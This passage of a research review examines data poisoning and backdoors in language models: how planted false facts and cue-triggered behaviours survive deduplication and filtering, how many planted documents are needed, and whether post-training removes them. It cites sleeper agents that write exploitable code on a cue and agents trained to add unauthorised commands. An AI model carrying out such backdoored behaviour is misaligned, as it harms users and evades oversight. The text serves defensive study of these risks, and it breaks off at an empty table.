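Deduplication reduced copied output by a factor of six to 14, and the models predicted new text about as well as before. C4's creators had already removed repeated paragraphs, but Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence 61,036 times in the dataset. Many of the near-duplicates were machine-made pages, identical except for the names of places, businesses and products. The measure of copying counts only long runs of text, so a model could give out a false address of a dozen tokens without it being counted.

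Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that models generate a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often, on average, as a sequence with one copy. This is why removing copies has such a large effect. The increase is much steeper than the log-linear curve that Carlini and colleagues found, but Carlini's team prompted the model with the text before each sequence, which elicits memorized text that the model would rarely generate otherwise.

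Carlini and colleagues also tested the three C4 models, grouping sequences by how often they occurred in the original collection. Among sequences with fewer than 35 copies, the model trained on unaltered data reproduced 3.6%, compared with 1.2% for the model trained after substring deduplication. The benefit disappeared above roughly 100 copies, and sequences with at least 408 copies were easier to extract than those in any less repeated group. Carlini and colleagues suspect that no method efficient enough to run on hundreds of gigabytes catches every copy. If so, deduplication is most likely to miss some copies of heavily repeated text, which most needs removing.

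The difference was larger for the OPT models, whose developers had also deduplicated the training data. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorized a smaller fraction of the Pile, GPT-Neo's training set, than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model did. But OPT's data differed from the Pile in other ways, so deduplication may explain only part of the difference.

### How developers deduplicate public code

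*Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) cites a finding by Lopes and colleagues that 70% of the files on GitHub are clones. Removing near-duplicates has therefore become a standard step in preparing code for training. Chopra traces the settings for this step through the BigCode project, which collected public code in a dataset called The Stack and trained the StarCoder models on it. The first version of The Stack compared single tokens and counted files as near-duplicates at a Jaccard similarity of 0.85. For a later model, SantaCoder, the developers compared sequences of five tokens and lowered the threshold to 0.7, which removed a further 16% to 20% of files. StarCoder and the second version of The Stack kept these settings.

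Some pipelines compare individual files, as OpenCoder's developers did, and others compare whole repositories, as DeepSeek-Coder's did. Both methods can catch a complete copy of a project. When programmers copy only a settings file into otherwise different projects, comparing files can find the copies, but comparing repositories will generally miss them. Comparing repositories keeps each remaining project complete, which is an advantage for training.

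*UltraData-Code* (2026) describes a pipeline that keeps half of each group of near-duplicate files rather than a single copy. It compares files across repositories, separately for each file extension, and ranks files from repositories with more GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, first. If 40 repositories contain nearly the same settings file with a false address, 20 copies of that address remain. Before the comparison, the pipeline dropped about 472 million JSON and XML records that an earlier screening had marked for deletion. Programmers often store settings in these formats, so the screening may also have removed configuration values. Together, the two steps cut the number of files by 44%, to 3.98 billion.

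Removing repeated passages can catch duplicates that comparing whole documents misses. Chopra notes that in RefinedWeb, a web corpus, this removed a further 18% of what MinHash had left. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tests a newer version of the method, partly on 562 billion tokens of web pages that contain code.

### Old versions of the same file

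These methods assume that a corpus contains one version of each repository. Developers increasingly also train models on repository histories to teach them how programmers change code. Chopra measured repetition in the histories of 306 randomly sampled public repositories and 25 mature projects. The full history of a typical repository contained the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code, and the history of a mature project contained 89. Histories are this repetitive because an edit usually changes a few lines and leaves the rest of the file as it was.

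Exact deduplication removed none of these copies, because no two versions were identical. BigCode's near-duplicate script reduced them to about two when Chopra ran it across versions, but Chopra knows of no published corpus whose developers have done this. StarCoder's developers did not remove near-duplicates from their 64 gigabytes of commits (recorded changes to a repository), but they limited the repetition by training mostly on a window of up to 32 lines around each change.

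A line of code stays in each new version of a file until somebody edits it. Chopra followed the bug fixes in SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real repairs to 12 Python projects, and found that the median fix appeared in 18 later versions of the files it had changed. A mistaken address would persist in much the same way, so a corpus built from full file versions could contain it many times even though only one programmer wrote it.

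Deduplication may also keep an outdated version of a file. BigCode's script keeps whichever version comes first in its input, regardless of date. When Chopra supplied the versions in an order unrelated to time, the script kept the current version of only 40% to 52% of files. Sorting the newest versions first raised this to 94% with almost no overhead. Without that sorting, the training data may still contain a false address that the project has since corrected. Even corpora with one version per repository can be out of date. Chopra cites a study by Jahanshahi and Mockus in which 17% of the files in the second version of The Stack had a newer version in their own repository, sometimes with bug fixes.

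Chopra measured only the data and makes no claim about how near-identical versions affect a model. Experiments on inexact copies of other text give some idea of the effect.

### What an inexact copy is worth

*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) measured how much an altered copy of a text adds to a model's memory of the original. The researchers used 100-token canaries that a language model had written to resemble ordinary text. A coin toss decided whether each canary went into the training data, and those that did went in with altered copies. The researchers trained four existing models, each with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters, on this data and tested how well a model's token probabilities separated the included canaries from the others. They repeated the training with known numbers of exact copies so that they could express the value of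 an altered copy as a fraction of an exact one.

| Altered copy | Value, where an exact copy is 1 |
|---|---|
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Reworded by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Reworded by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Reworded by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Two copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced thus had more effect than one exact copy. The rewordings had less effect, although they kept the meaning. Their value rose with the number of word sequences they shared with the original. Replacing ten tokens with plausible alternatives gave a value of 0.65, compared with 0.54 for random ones. Shilov and colleagues conclude that the models mainly memorized tokens rather than meaning, but add that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently.

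They then looked for inexact copies in SlimPajama, an open corpus of 627 billion tokens. Its makers had cut 49.6% of the bytes by removing near-duplicate documents, but more than 700,000 sequences still occurred at least 1,000 times. The researchers took 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each and searched a twentieth of the corpus for similar ones. From this sample, they estimated that the whole corpus held an average of about 4,000 more copies of each sequence that differed only slightly. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ in little more than the name and a few facts. Similar near-copies left in C4 may explain why heavily repeated text remained extractable after cleaning.

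### Learning a fact from different wordings

The canary experiments measured memory of a whole passage. A planted fact can appear in different passages that all give the same address, and *Hubble* includes a test much closer to that case. Wei and colleagues trained two additional models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, replacing the repeated copies of each biography with reworded versions. If the original training data had 16 copies of a biography, the new training data had 16 different rewordings, written by GPT-4.1 mini. A program accepted a rewording only if it contained every personal detail from the original, so the details repeated exactly while the text around them changed.

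Both models learned details from the rewordings. In the easiest test, the prompt contained the rest of the biography and the model chose the missing detail from a list. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 100% after training on exact copies and 89% after training on rewordings. When the prompt gave only the person's name, the larger model did better after training on rewordings than on exact copies at high repetition counts. Wei and colleagues infer that varied wording builds a memory that depends less on the original phrasing. The smaller model trained on rewordings could pick details from a list but could not produce them from a name alone.

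This finding is consistent with the low values Shilov and colleagues measured for rewordings. A model may remember little of any one page's wording and still learn the fact, because the name and the detail appear together on every page. For a planted address, remembering the fact matters more than remembering the wording, at least in a chat window, where the request contains little more than a name.

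Rewording did prevent learning when Wei and colleagues applied it to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Neither model then scored above chance on the original questions. Perhaps the biographies were easier to learn because each detail kept its exact form, whereas an MMLU answer is only the letter of an option, which the model has to connect with a question in new words. If so, an address or a package name is more like the details in the biographies.

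Deduplication compares texts, not the facts in them, so it has no good way to catch a false address repeated across different texts. Kandpal and colleagues describe detecting sequences with similar meaning but different wording as a challenging open problem. Newer methods such as SemDeDup compare numerical representations of meaning, but Chopra reports that researchers have applied them to web text and not to code histories. These methods also compare whole documents, so a weather tutorial and a farmer's irrigation program would count as different even if both used the same false address.

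### What filters respond to

Developers filter training data as well as deduplicating it. For web text, simple rules remove pages that are too short, repetitive or full of symbols, and a language filter removes pages that don't appear to be in English. A quality classifier then scores the remaining pages by how closely they resemble good training text. None of these filters checks whether a statement is true.

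In July 2026, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimated that 0.13% of Common Crawl documents could carry text inserted through comments past all of these stages and into a final training corpus. Common Crawl is a public archive of the web, and the researchers worked on its stored pages without changing any live sites. The estimate covers documents that could carry inserted text, not the amount of false text already there. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

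The filters removed most of the pages with comments. About 5.5% of the pages passed with inserted text and 7.2% passed with their original comments, and the researchers concluded that the inserted text had no significant effect on filtering. Adding a deduplication step did not change how many pages passed.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In a separate test, rewriting preserved about two thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Planted addresses may survive at a different rate, because an address, unlike a claim, can't be reworded and still work.

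### Copies in forks and independent mentions

Deduplication works best on forks, which are copies of a repository that other users make to work on separately. If a false address has spread only because 40 people forked the same project and changed little, a pipeline that keeps one copy reduces 40 repetitions to one. This is substantial protection, because a single copy seldom had a visible effect in *Hubble*, though larger models may need fewer copies. The protection is weaker if the pipeline keeps half of each group of duplicates or trains on the project's history. Deduplication does not protect an agent that opens one of the forks while it works.

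It also matters which copy is kept. Suppose ten of the 40 users noticed the mistake and corrected the address. The files still differ by only one line, so near-duplicate removal puts the true and false versions in the same group. It may keep the file from the most popular repository or the first one in the input. Neither rule takes the address into account, so deduplication may keep a false version and remove all ten corrected ones.

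If 40 people independently state the false address in tutorials, forum answers and their own programs, deduplication should leave nearly all 40 mentions. *Hubble* suggests that a model can learn from these separate mentions almost as well as from exact copies, and sometimes better. The number of independently written pages therefore indicates the risk better than the number of search results, most of which may be forks of one project.

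Deduplication also removes copies of the true address. The weather service's official example may appear unchanged in hundreds of projects, and deduplication can reduce those copies to a single file, just as it does with a false example. The number of files left roughly matches the number of separate authors, so the true address has an advantage only if more people wrote about it in their own words. Developers could not solve this by limiting how often any fact may appear, because models also learn real addresses through repetition.

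## Whether the number or the share of planted examples matters

Independently written pages with the false weather address can survive deduplication and filtering. A larger corpus reduces their share of the text, but this protects a model only if absorption depends on that share rather than the number of pages.

Until recently, research on poisoned pretraining data mostly assumed that the share of planted text mattered, rather than the number of examples. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data. On that assumption, large models look hard to poison, because developers train them on more text. Under a widely used rule, Chinchilla-optimal training, a model trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 600 million parameters then trains on 12 billion tokens, and an attacker needs to plant 12 million of them to reach 0.1%. A model with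 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion tokens, so the attacker needs 260 million. The AI company Anthropic argues that planted text would probably never exist in such volumes, so experiments that assume a percentage reveal little about large models.

### 250 documents at four model sizes

Souly and colleagues planted the same numbers of documents (100, 250 or 500) at random positions in training corpora ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount. This made eight combinations of model and corpus size. They trained each combination three times with each number of planted documents, using different random seeds, for a total of 72 runs.

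The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular cue. The team chose this behaviour because it can be measured in a pretrained model, whereas most other backdoors can be measured only after fine-tuning. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the cue and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 50 equally likely tokens. The team counted an increase of more than 50 after the cue as a success, which meant the text was noticeably degraded.

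With 250 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the backdoor failed at every size. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's 260-billion-token corpus. The next table compares this with the older assumption.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
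|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The share fell by a factor of 22 from the smallest model to the largest, and the backdoor worked in all four. But in Anthropic's charts of the runs with 250 documents, the 600-million-parameter model began to respond to the cue only after about three quarters of its training and ended with an increase of about 240, while the other three ended at roughly 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the four curves overlap.

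The charts also show that the effect appeared after the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models had seen about 100 to 125 planted documents, and after the smallest model had seen about 150 to 250. The runs with 100 documents therefore seem to have ended just before the effect would have appeared, at least in the larger models. If anything, the larger models needed slightly fewer documents.

### Other behaviours, and fine-tuning

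Souly and colleagues tested whether the pattern held for behavior other than gibberish by planting a cue that makes a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its pretraining from a version its developers had published from the halfway point. The planted share of the new data ranged from 0.1% to 5%. After the same number of planted examples, the cue worked about equally well at every share.

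The exception concerned batches, the groups of examples a model processes between updates to its weights. When a batch contained many planted examples, the model needed more of them in total. The researchers suspect that the number of updates involving planted text matters, as well as the number of planted examples. In a related test, they resumed training from versions of Pythia that had already seen 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text. With the learning rate held constant, the cue worked well in all three after four batches made up entirely of planted examples, so a model that had read four times as much clean text was no harder to poison. But four batches of 1,024 sequences contain about 4,100 planted examples, far more than 250, though packing them into four updates may have raised the number needed.

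Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a cue. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and success still depended mainly on the number of planted examples. They also taught the German switch to GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 planted examples. That range is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. The learning rate had a bigger effect than the amount of clean data. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of planted examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

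They then searched by computer for a formula that fits these results. For GPT-3.5-turbo, with n examples in total and k of them planted, it found

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

Each further planted example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, which moves the success rate towards 1. For a success rate of 80%, k is about 32 planted examples when n is 1,000, about 35 when n is 10,000 and about 37 when n is 100,000. These values are lower than the 50 to 90 the team observed, perhaps because the published constants are rounded, so only the trend is useful. Making the dataset 100 times larger adds about five planted examples, because k grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. For Pythia's pretraining, the best formula did not contain n. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit equally well over the range they tested.

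### How the effect fades

All these counts describe a model soon after it has seen the planted text. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the German switch slowly became less reliable. Versions that had all switched nearly 100% of the time lost the behaviour at different rates, depending on how the planted examples had been spread over the batches. One version lost it faster than another at first but switched more reliably after 3,000 steps. The number of planted examples alone therefore doesn't determine how long the effect lasts.

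When the Llama model saw all its planted examples first in fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Training that directly contradicted the behaviour needed far fewer examples. When the researchers taught poisoned models to answer German questions in English, about 100 examples cut the success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia.

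The researchers knew which behaviour to contradict. A developer who doesn't know about the false weather address won't write examples that correct it, and ordinary post-training data may never mention the service, so the slow decline under unrelated clean text is probably the better comparison for a planted fact.

### Whether growth makes models easier to poison

Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models scale up. They argue that a fixed number of planted examples is enough whatever the model's size, while training corpora grow along with models and give outsiders more places to contribute text.

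There is strong evidence that a fixed number of planted examples is enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish. Applying this result to other behaviors or larger models is an extrapolation. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, 58 times the largest corpus in the experiment. In the main runs, model and corpus also grew together, so the required number could have stayed constant because two effects cancelled out, with more clean text weakening the backdoor and larger models learning it from fewer examples. The extra runs with the two smaller models addressed this by changing the corpus size without changing the model. The effect appeared after about the same number of planted documents whether the corpus was half, equal to or twice the standard size. This makes a strong influence of clean text unlikely, but only within that fourfold range.

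Corpora don't always grow because models do. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens is trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, nearly a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio. If larger models compensate for the dilution of planted examples, a small model trained on that much text lacks that compensation. A larger corpus helps an attacker only if outsiders can add pages to the additional sources and those pages survive cleaning.

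The conclusion also needs evidence that larger models are at least as susceptible as smaller ones when the data stay the same. The results are mixed. Hu and colleagues trained agents of three sizes on the same 100-billion-token corpus, with the same planted text, and the backdoor was more reliable in the larger ones. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, poisoned a classifier that labels prompts as malicious or harmless. Five planted examples had no effect on a version with 1.5 billion parameters but produced 58% success in one with 7 billion. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found nearly the same threshold in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. None of these comparisons shows that a larger model is harder to poison with the same data, but they don't show what happens when the clean data grow much faster than the model.

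### The opposite result in Hubble

In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues tested part of that question by inserting the same copies into a corpus of 100 billion tokens and one of 500 billion. The smaller corpus was the beginning of the larger one, so the two did not differ in source or quality. Memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus, on nearly every test across book passages, biographies, chats and benchmark questions.

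Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. They recommend diluting sensitive data by training on more text, while the findings of Souly and colleagues imply almost the opposite advice. If dilution works, the false weather address becomes less of a problem as the corpus grows, provided nobody adds more pages that contain it.

The experiment shows that more than the number of copies matters, but not that the share alone does. If only the share mattered, 80 copies in the larger corpus would have the same effect as 16 in the smaller one, because the text would be equally frequent in both. No two copy levels in *Hubble* differ by a factor of five, so this can't be tested with its results. The true rule could lie anywhere between the two extremes. For instance, a fivefold increase in clean text might raise the number of copies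 needed by 50%.

### Three possible reasons for the difference

Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers measured success. The gibberish test has a threshold, and every model with 250 documents ended far above it, so a moderately weaker effect would still exceed it. The *Hubble* tests can detect weak memories, and corpus size makes a visible difference to those. At 64 copies and above, the loss comparison separated seen from unseen texts almost perfectly even in the larger corpus, so any dilution would be hard to see. Testing only 100, 250 and 500 documents could also hide a difference, because a model that needs 110 documents and one that needs 240 both fail at 100 and succeed at 250. But the charts of success against documents seen are finer-grained and show no clear delay in the larger corpora, so the choice of measure is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement.

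The experiments also covered different ranges. In the largest run by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents in 260 billion tokens meant one planted document about every billion tokens. In *Hubble*, 16 copies meant one every 6 billion tokens in the smaller corpus and one every 31 billion in the larger. The *Hubble* runs with early insertions showed that models forget text that doesn't recur, and longer gaps leave more time for forgetting. The amount of text per parameter differed too. Souly and colleagues trained on up to 40 tokens per parameter, whereas the 8-billion-parameter *Hubble* model was trained on about 12 with the smaller corpus and 62 with the larger. Both results could be correct if clean text causes little forgetting when the planted text recurs often and much more when it recurs rarely.

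The studies also differ in what the model had to learn. Each of the 250 documents taught the same simple link between a cue and random output, so the model did not have to remember any particular gibberish. Because the cue was rare, clean text contained little that would weaken that link. By contrast, a model must reproduce an invented person's email address or identifier exactly and attach it to the right name among many. A false endpoint without a trigger is much more like the email address, so *Hubble* is probably the better guide to planted facts of that kind, while the 250-document result is more informative about backdoors.

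### When the share does decide

Experiments on invented biographies give a possible reason why facts in particular should depend on the share. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies with web text and trained models to complete details such as a birthplace or an employer. The wording varied each time a biography appeared. A 70-million-parameter model learning 320,000 biographies got almost nothing right when they made up 25% of the text or less, and its accuracy began to improve steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model learning four times as many biographies stayed near zero at 30% but reached 80% accuracy at 40%.

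More repetition didn't help below these critical shares. The researchers kept the biographies at 20% and extended training to 512 billion tokens, so the smaller model saw each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times, but accuracy stayed near zero in both. This result is hard to reconcile with any rule that depends only on the number of copies.

Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, much as Huang and colleagues do for rare tasks. If a fact comes up too rarely, the model gains more by using the same capacity for ordinary web text, however long training lasts. When every fact in a dataset is equally frequent, they all become worth storing at about the same share of the training data, so the change is abrupt.

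The theory also implies that the critical share should fall as models grow. Gu and colleagues assume that the loss on web text falls with model capacity M as M^(−α). One more unit of capacity spent on web text then lowers the loss by αM^(−α−1). A fact is worth storing only if it brings a larger gain than that, so the minimum frequency at which a model stores it falls in proportion to M^(−α−1), which is faster than 1/M.

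Suppose, for illustration, that α = 0.3. In a model ten times as large, the minimum frequency is then about 20 times lower. If the corpus also grows tenfold, a fixed number of planted pages becomes only ten times rarer, so the pages are more likely to be worth storing. If only the corpus grows, the pages become rarer but the minimum doesn't change. The theory therefore helps with the dispute, because it predicts that a larger corpus gives no protection when the model grows with it, as in the main runs by Souly and colleagues, and some protection when the model stays the same size, as in *Hubble*.

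The theory doesn't fit perfectly. It describes models trained long enough to make the best use of their capacity, so it doesn't predict how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact in the first place. It also predicts that the two smaller gibberish models would be harder to poison in the larger corpora. They weren't, perhaps because a single link between a cue and noise takes up so little capacity. The biographies also filled a large part of the training data, and facts about hundreds of thousands of people competed for space in small models, whereas one false address takes up far less. Wei and colleagues found little sign of competition in *Hubble*, where models trained with only one type of inserted text memorized it about as well as a model trained with all of them.

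### Few or many clean examples to outweigh a planted one

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, September 2026) studies how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text as the poison share ε rises, and shows mathematically how this effect can follow different rules in different conditions. It doesn't study whether a cue works or whether the model reproduces a planted string, so it bears on the dispute only by analogy.

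In their own pretraining runs, the damage grew approximately as a power of ε, and the exponent was not a whole number. This is surprising because they prove that if the loss depends smoothly on ε, the damage should generally grow with ε², so doubling the share quadruples it. To get other exponents, they analyse a simplified regression problem with P separate quantities to estimate and D training examples. The clean data include rare but very large values, and a number q describes how rare these values are. The method cuts off extreme values to limit the poison's effect.

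The exponent then depends on how much clean data there is for each quantity. If the ratio of P to D stays fixed while ε becomes very small, the added error is proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)). If clean data first become plentiful for every quantity, it is proportional to ε^(2−2/q). For q = 2 the exponents are 1/2 and 1, so cutting the poison share by a factor of 100 cuts the added error by a factor of 10 in the first case and 100 in the second.

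When each quantity has only a few clean examples, one poisoned example can completely spoil the estimate. Lowering the share of poisoned examples then spoils fewer estimates, but those few are as bad as before. When each quantity has many clean examples, the poison is averaged with them and every estimate is slightly off, so lowering the share improves them all.

By analogy, 40 false pages about an obscure weather service may determine what a model outputs about it, because the corpus contains little else on the subject. The same 40 pages would probably have less influence if thousands of programmers had written about the service, because many other pages would give the true address. Text about cooking or football lowers the planted pages' share of the whole corpus but doesn't contradict them. If 40 pages give the false address and ten give the true one, 80% of the pages that give an address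 are false, whether the corpus contains 10 billion tokens or a trillion.

This distinction can't explain why *Hubble* and the gibberish experiment have conflicting results, since neither an invented person nor an artificial cue has a correct version elsewhere in the corpus. It does suggest that, for planted facts, the share of pages about the same service may matter more than the share of the whole corpus. None of these pretraining experiments varied the share of pages about the same service. Halder and colleagues stress that their exact results hold for the simplified problem and that the link to language models remains a hypothesis.

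### Thresholds from 25 examples to a thousand

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can vary the numbers of planted and clean examples separately, and the clean examples are often of the same kind as the planted ones. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) did this most thoroughly in *SilentCall*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent model to add an unauthorised command to its normal ones once the system date reached a chosen year. Their 161 runs used between 25 and 3,181 planted conversations and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as established if it appeared in at least 90% of the tests in which the date had reached that year.

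No run with fewer than 750 planted conversations met that standard, and 750 were not enough even when they made up 49% of the data. Success was common with about 1,000 or more. It showed no steady trend with the share of planted conversations. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. Four runs with the same data sizes finished with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

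The number of planted examples determined whether the model learned the command, while the ratio of planted to clean conversations affected how often it used the command without the cue. When planted conversations did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successfully poisoned models showed the behaviour in at most 2% of tests without the cue. When they did, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. A study that records only success with the cue would miss the effect of the ratio.

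The figure of 750 is far above the thresholds in other fine-tuning studies. Tan and colleagues taught models to answer harmful requests with a single word of agreement when a cue was present. The models almost always did so when their training data contained more than about 50 planted examples, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. After that word, the Llama models often continued with harmful text, while GPT-3.5-turbo tended to stop, so the threshold of 50 may not apply to harmful output.

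Lelle found an even lower threshold. The smaller classifier let through 31% of malicious prompts with the cue after 15 planted examples, 73% after 20 and 94% after 24, averaged over three seeds, and all of them after 25. Lelle trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, and left the model's own weights unchanged. With 25 planted examples, the attack succeeded only 53% of the time when the adapter was half as large, and 79% of the time when the adapter was the original size but the cue was different.

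| Planted behaviour | Model | Planted examples needed for reliable success | Other data in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a malicious prompt as harmless | 1.5 billion parameters | about 25 | 546 clean examples |
| Reply with one word of agreement | 1 billion and 8 billion parameters | about 50 | 1,000 to 10,000 examples in total |
| Switch from English to German | GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 to 90 | 1,000 to 100,000 examples in total |
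| Add an unauthorised command | 4 billion parameters | about 1,000, and never below 750 | 795 to 3,181 clean examples |

The numbers are not strictly comparable. "Reliable" means at least 80% for the German switch, at least 90% for the command and close to 100% in the other two rows. Training length also differed. Lelle's adapters were trained on up to 3,200 examples drawn from a set of fewer than 600, so each planted example came up five or six times, and 25 examples amounted to about 140 exposures. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo on each example once. The classifier did not learn faster than GPT-3.5-turbo when measured by exposures.

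Even so, exposures and definitions are unlikely to account for a factor of 20 or more. The difficulty of the task probably explains much of it. Learning to say one word after an unusual cue is easy, whereas the agent had to detect the year in otherwise identical conversations, write an extra command correctly and leave the rest of its work unchanged. Differences of this kind are much larger than the effect of clean data in any of the fine-tuning studies.

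Clean data don't always weaken a planted behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that a model fine-tuned on 5,000 planted examples never showed the associated behaviour, but showed it in 72% of answers to prompts with the cue after they added 100,000 clean examples of the same type.

"Near-constant", in the title of the paper by Souly and colleagues, therefore means that the number of planted documents needed for a given behaviour barely changes with the size of the model and the corpus. It does not mean that 250 documents are enough for any behaviour, or that fewer are safe. In a harder task, Hu and colleagues planted ten times as many, 2,500, and the resulting agent issued the planted command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for planted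 code. Nobody has run the same experiment with a false address, varying the number of pages that state it, the number that state the true one and the amount of unrelated text. Until someone does, developers have no good reason to treat a large corpus or a small number of planted pages as protection.

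## Whether planted code and commands survive the training of an agent

Most experiments that varied the number or share of planted examples tested a model soon after it had seen them, but a coding assistant goes through further training before anyone uses it. The assistant would also have to reproduce a specific false endpoint, dependency or setting, which requires more exact output than gibberish does. Either difference could make planted text less dangerous in practice.

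### Steering a completion tool in 2020

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) gave the first demonstration on code in *You Autocomplete Me*. They trained two completion models on 2,800 popular Python repositories. One was based on GPT-2 and had just over 100 million parameters. The other followed Pythia, a design used in Microsoft's Visual Studio editor and unrelated to the later open models of the same name.

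In most tests, the researchers added 800 to 2,400 files that gave a security setting an unsafe value. They then measured how often the unsafe value was the model's top suggestion in other people's code.

| Setting | GPT-2 model, before and after | Pythia model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption mode | 0% and 100% | 0% and 0% |
| Version of a security protocol | 2.2% and 90.5% | 0% and 39.5% |
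| Rounds used to turn a password into a key | 0.6% and 77.4% | not tested |

The planted files barely changed the GPT-2 model's ordinary accuracy. The correct completion was among its first five suggestions 92.7% of the time without the files and 92.6% to 92.9% with them.

These settings were easier to plant than a false endpoint would be. Each unsafe value was a real option that some programmers still used, and the clean GPT-2 model already had it among its first five suggestions in 91% to 100% of cases, so the planted files only had to move it to the top. A false address would not be among the suggestions until the model had learned it. The models were also tested right after this training, with no later stage that might have undone the effect.

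### Clean training after the planting

Two studies from 2024 tested whether post-training removes a planted behaviour, with partly conflicting results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the better-known one, in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned "sleeper agents" that wrote secure code normally and exploitable code when a cue was present. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour) did not reliably remove this behaviour. With the cue, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. In some cases adversarial training made the models respond to the cue more precisely, so similar prompts were less likely to reveal the problem.

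Hubinger's team planted the behaviour by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, which is very different from a few pages scattered through a web corpus. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted text in the pretraining data instead. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted, then turned them into chat assistants with clean data. Each model had one of four planted behaviours: producing gibberish, repeating the confidential text in its prompt, complying with harmful requests, or favouring a chosen answer when comparing two things.

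Every planted behavior survived except compliance with harmful requests. Gibberish was the most durable. The model produced it after the cue on up to 100% of prompts, and it survived even when the planted share was 0.001%, or a million tokens. The biased comparisons are the closest to a planted fact, because they needed no cue and some were false, such as a claim about which of two rivers is longer. Zhang and colleagues counted a success when the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, which is an easier test than having the model state it unprompted.

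Safety training probably overwrote the compliance because it contained many harmful requests with safe answers, whereas nothing in it contradicted the biased comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that their models were too weak to learn such a complex behaviour properly. When the cue was present, the models often produced incoherent text, so some trace of the planting remained. If the first explanation is right, ordinary post-training would probably leave a false endpoint in place.

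### Agents trained on planted text only in pretraining

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested whether planted text could affect what an agent does, as well as what a chatbot writes. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, again with a planted share of 0.1%. Three further stages of training contained no planted text. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, many of them command-line tasks. The second was preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers, which raises the probability of the better answer to a request relative to the worse one. The third was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks whose results a program could check.

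The researchers then gave each agent about 1,000 new prompts in each of two conditions, A and B, which had different cues. The agent attempted every prompt 32 times. The main measure is the share of prompts for which the planted command appeared in at least one of the 32 attempts. The last column of the table gives the share of all attempts that contained it. The figures are averages of three training runs.

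| Condition and model size | Success in any of 32 attempts | Lowest and highest run | Success in a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
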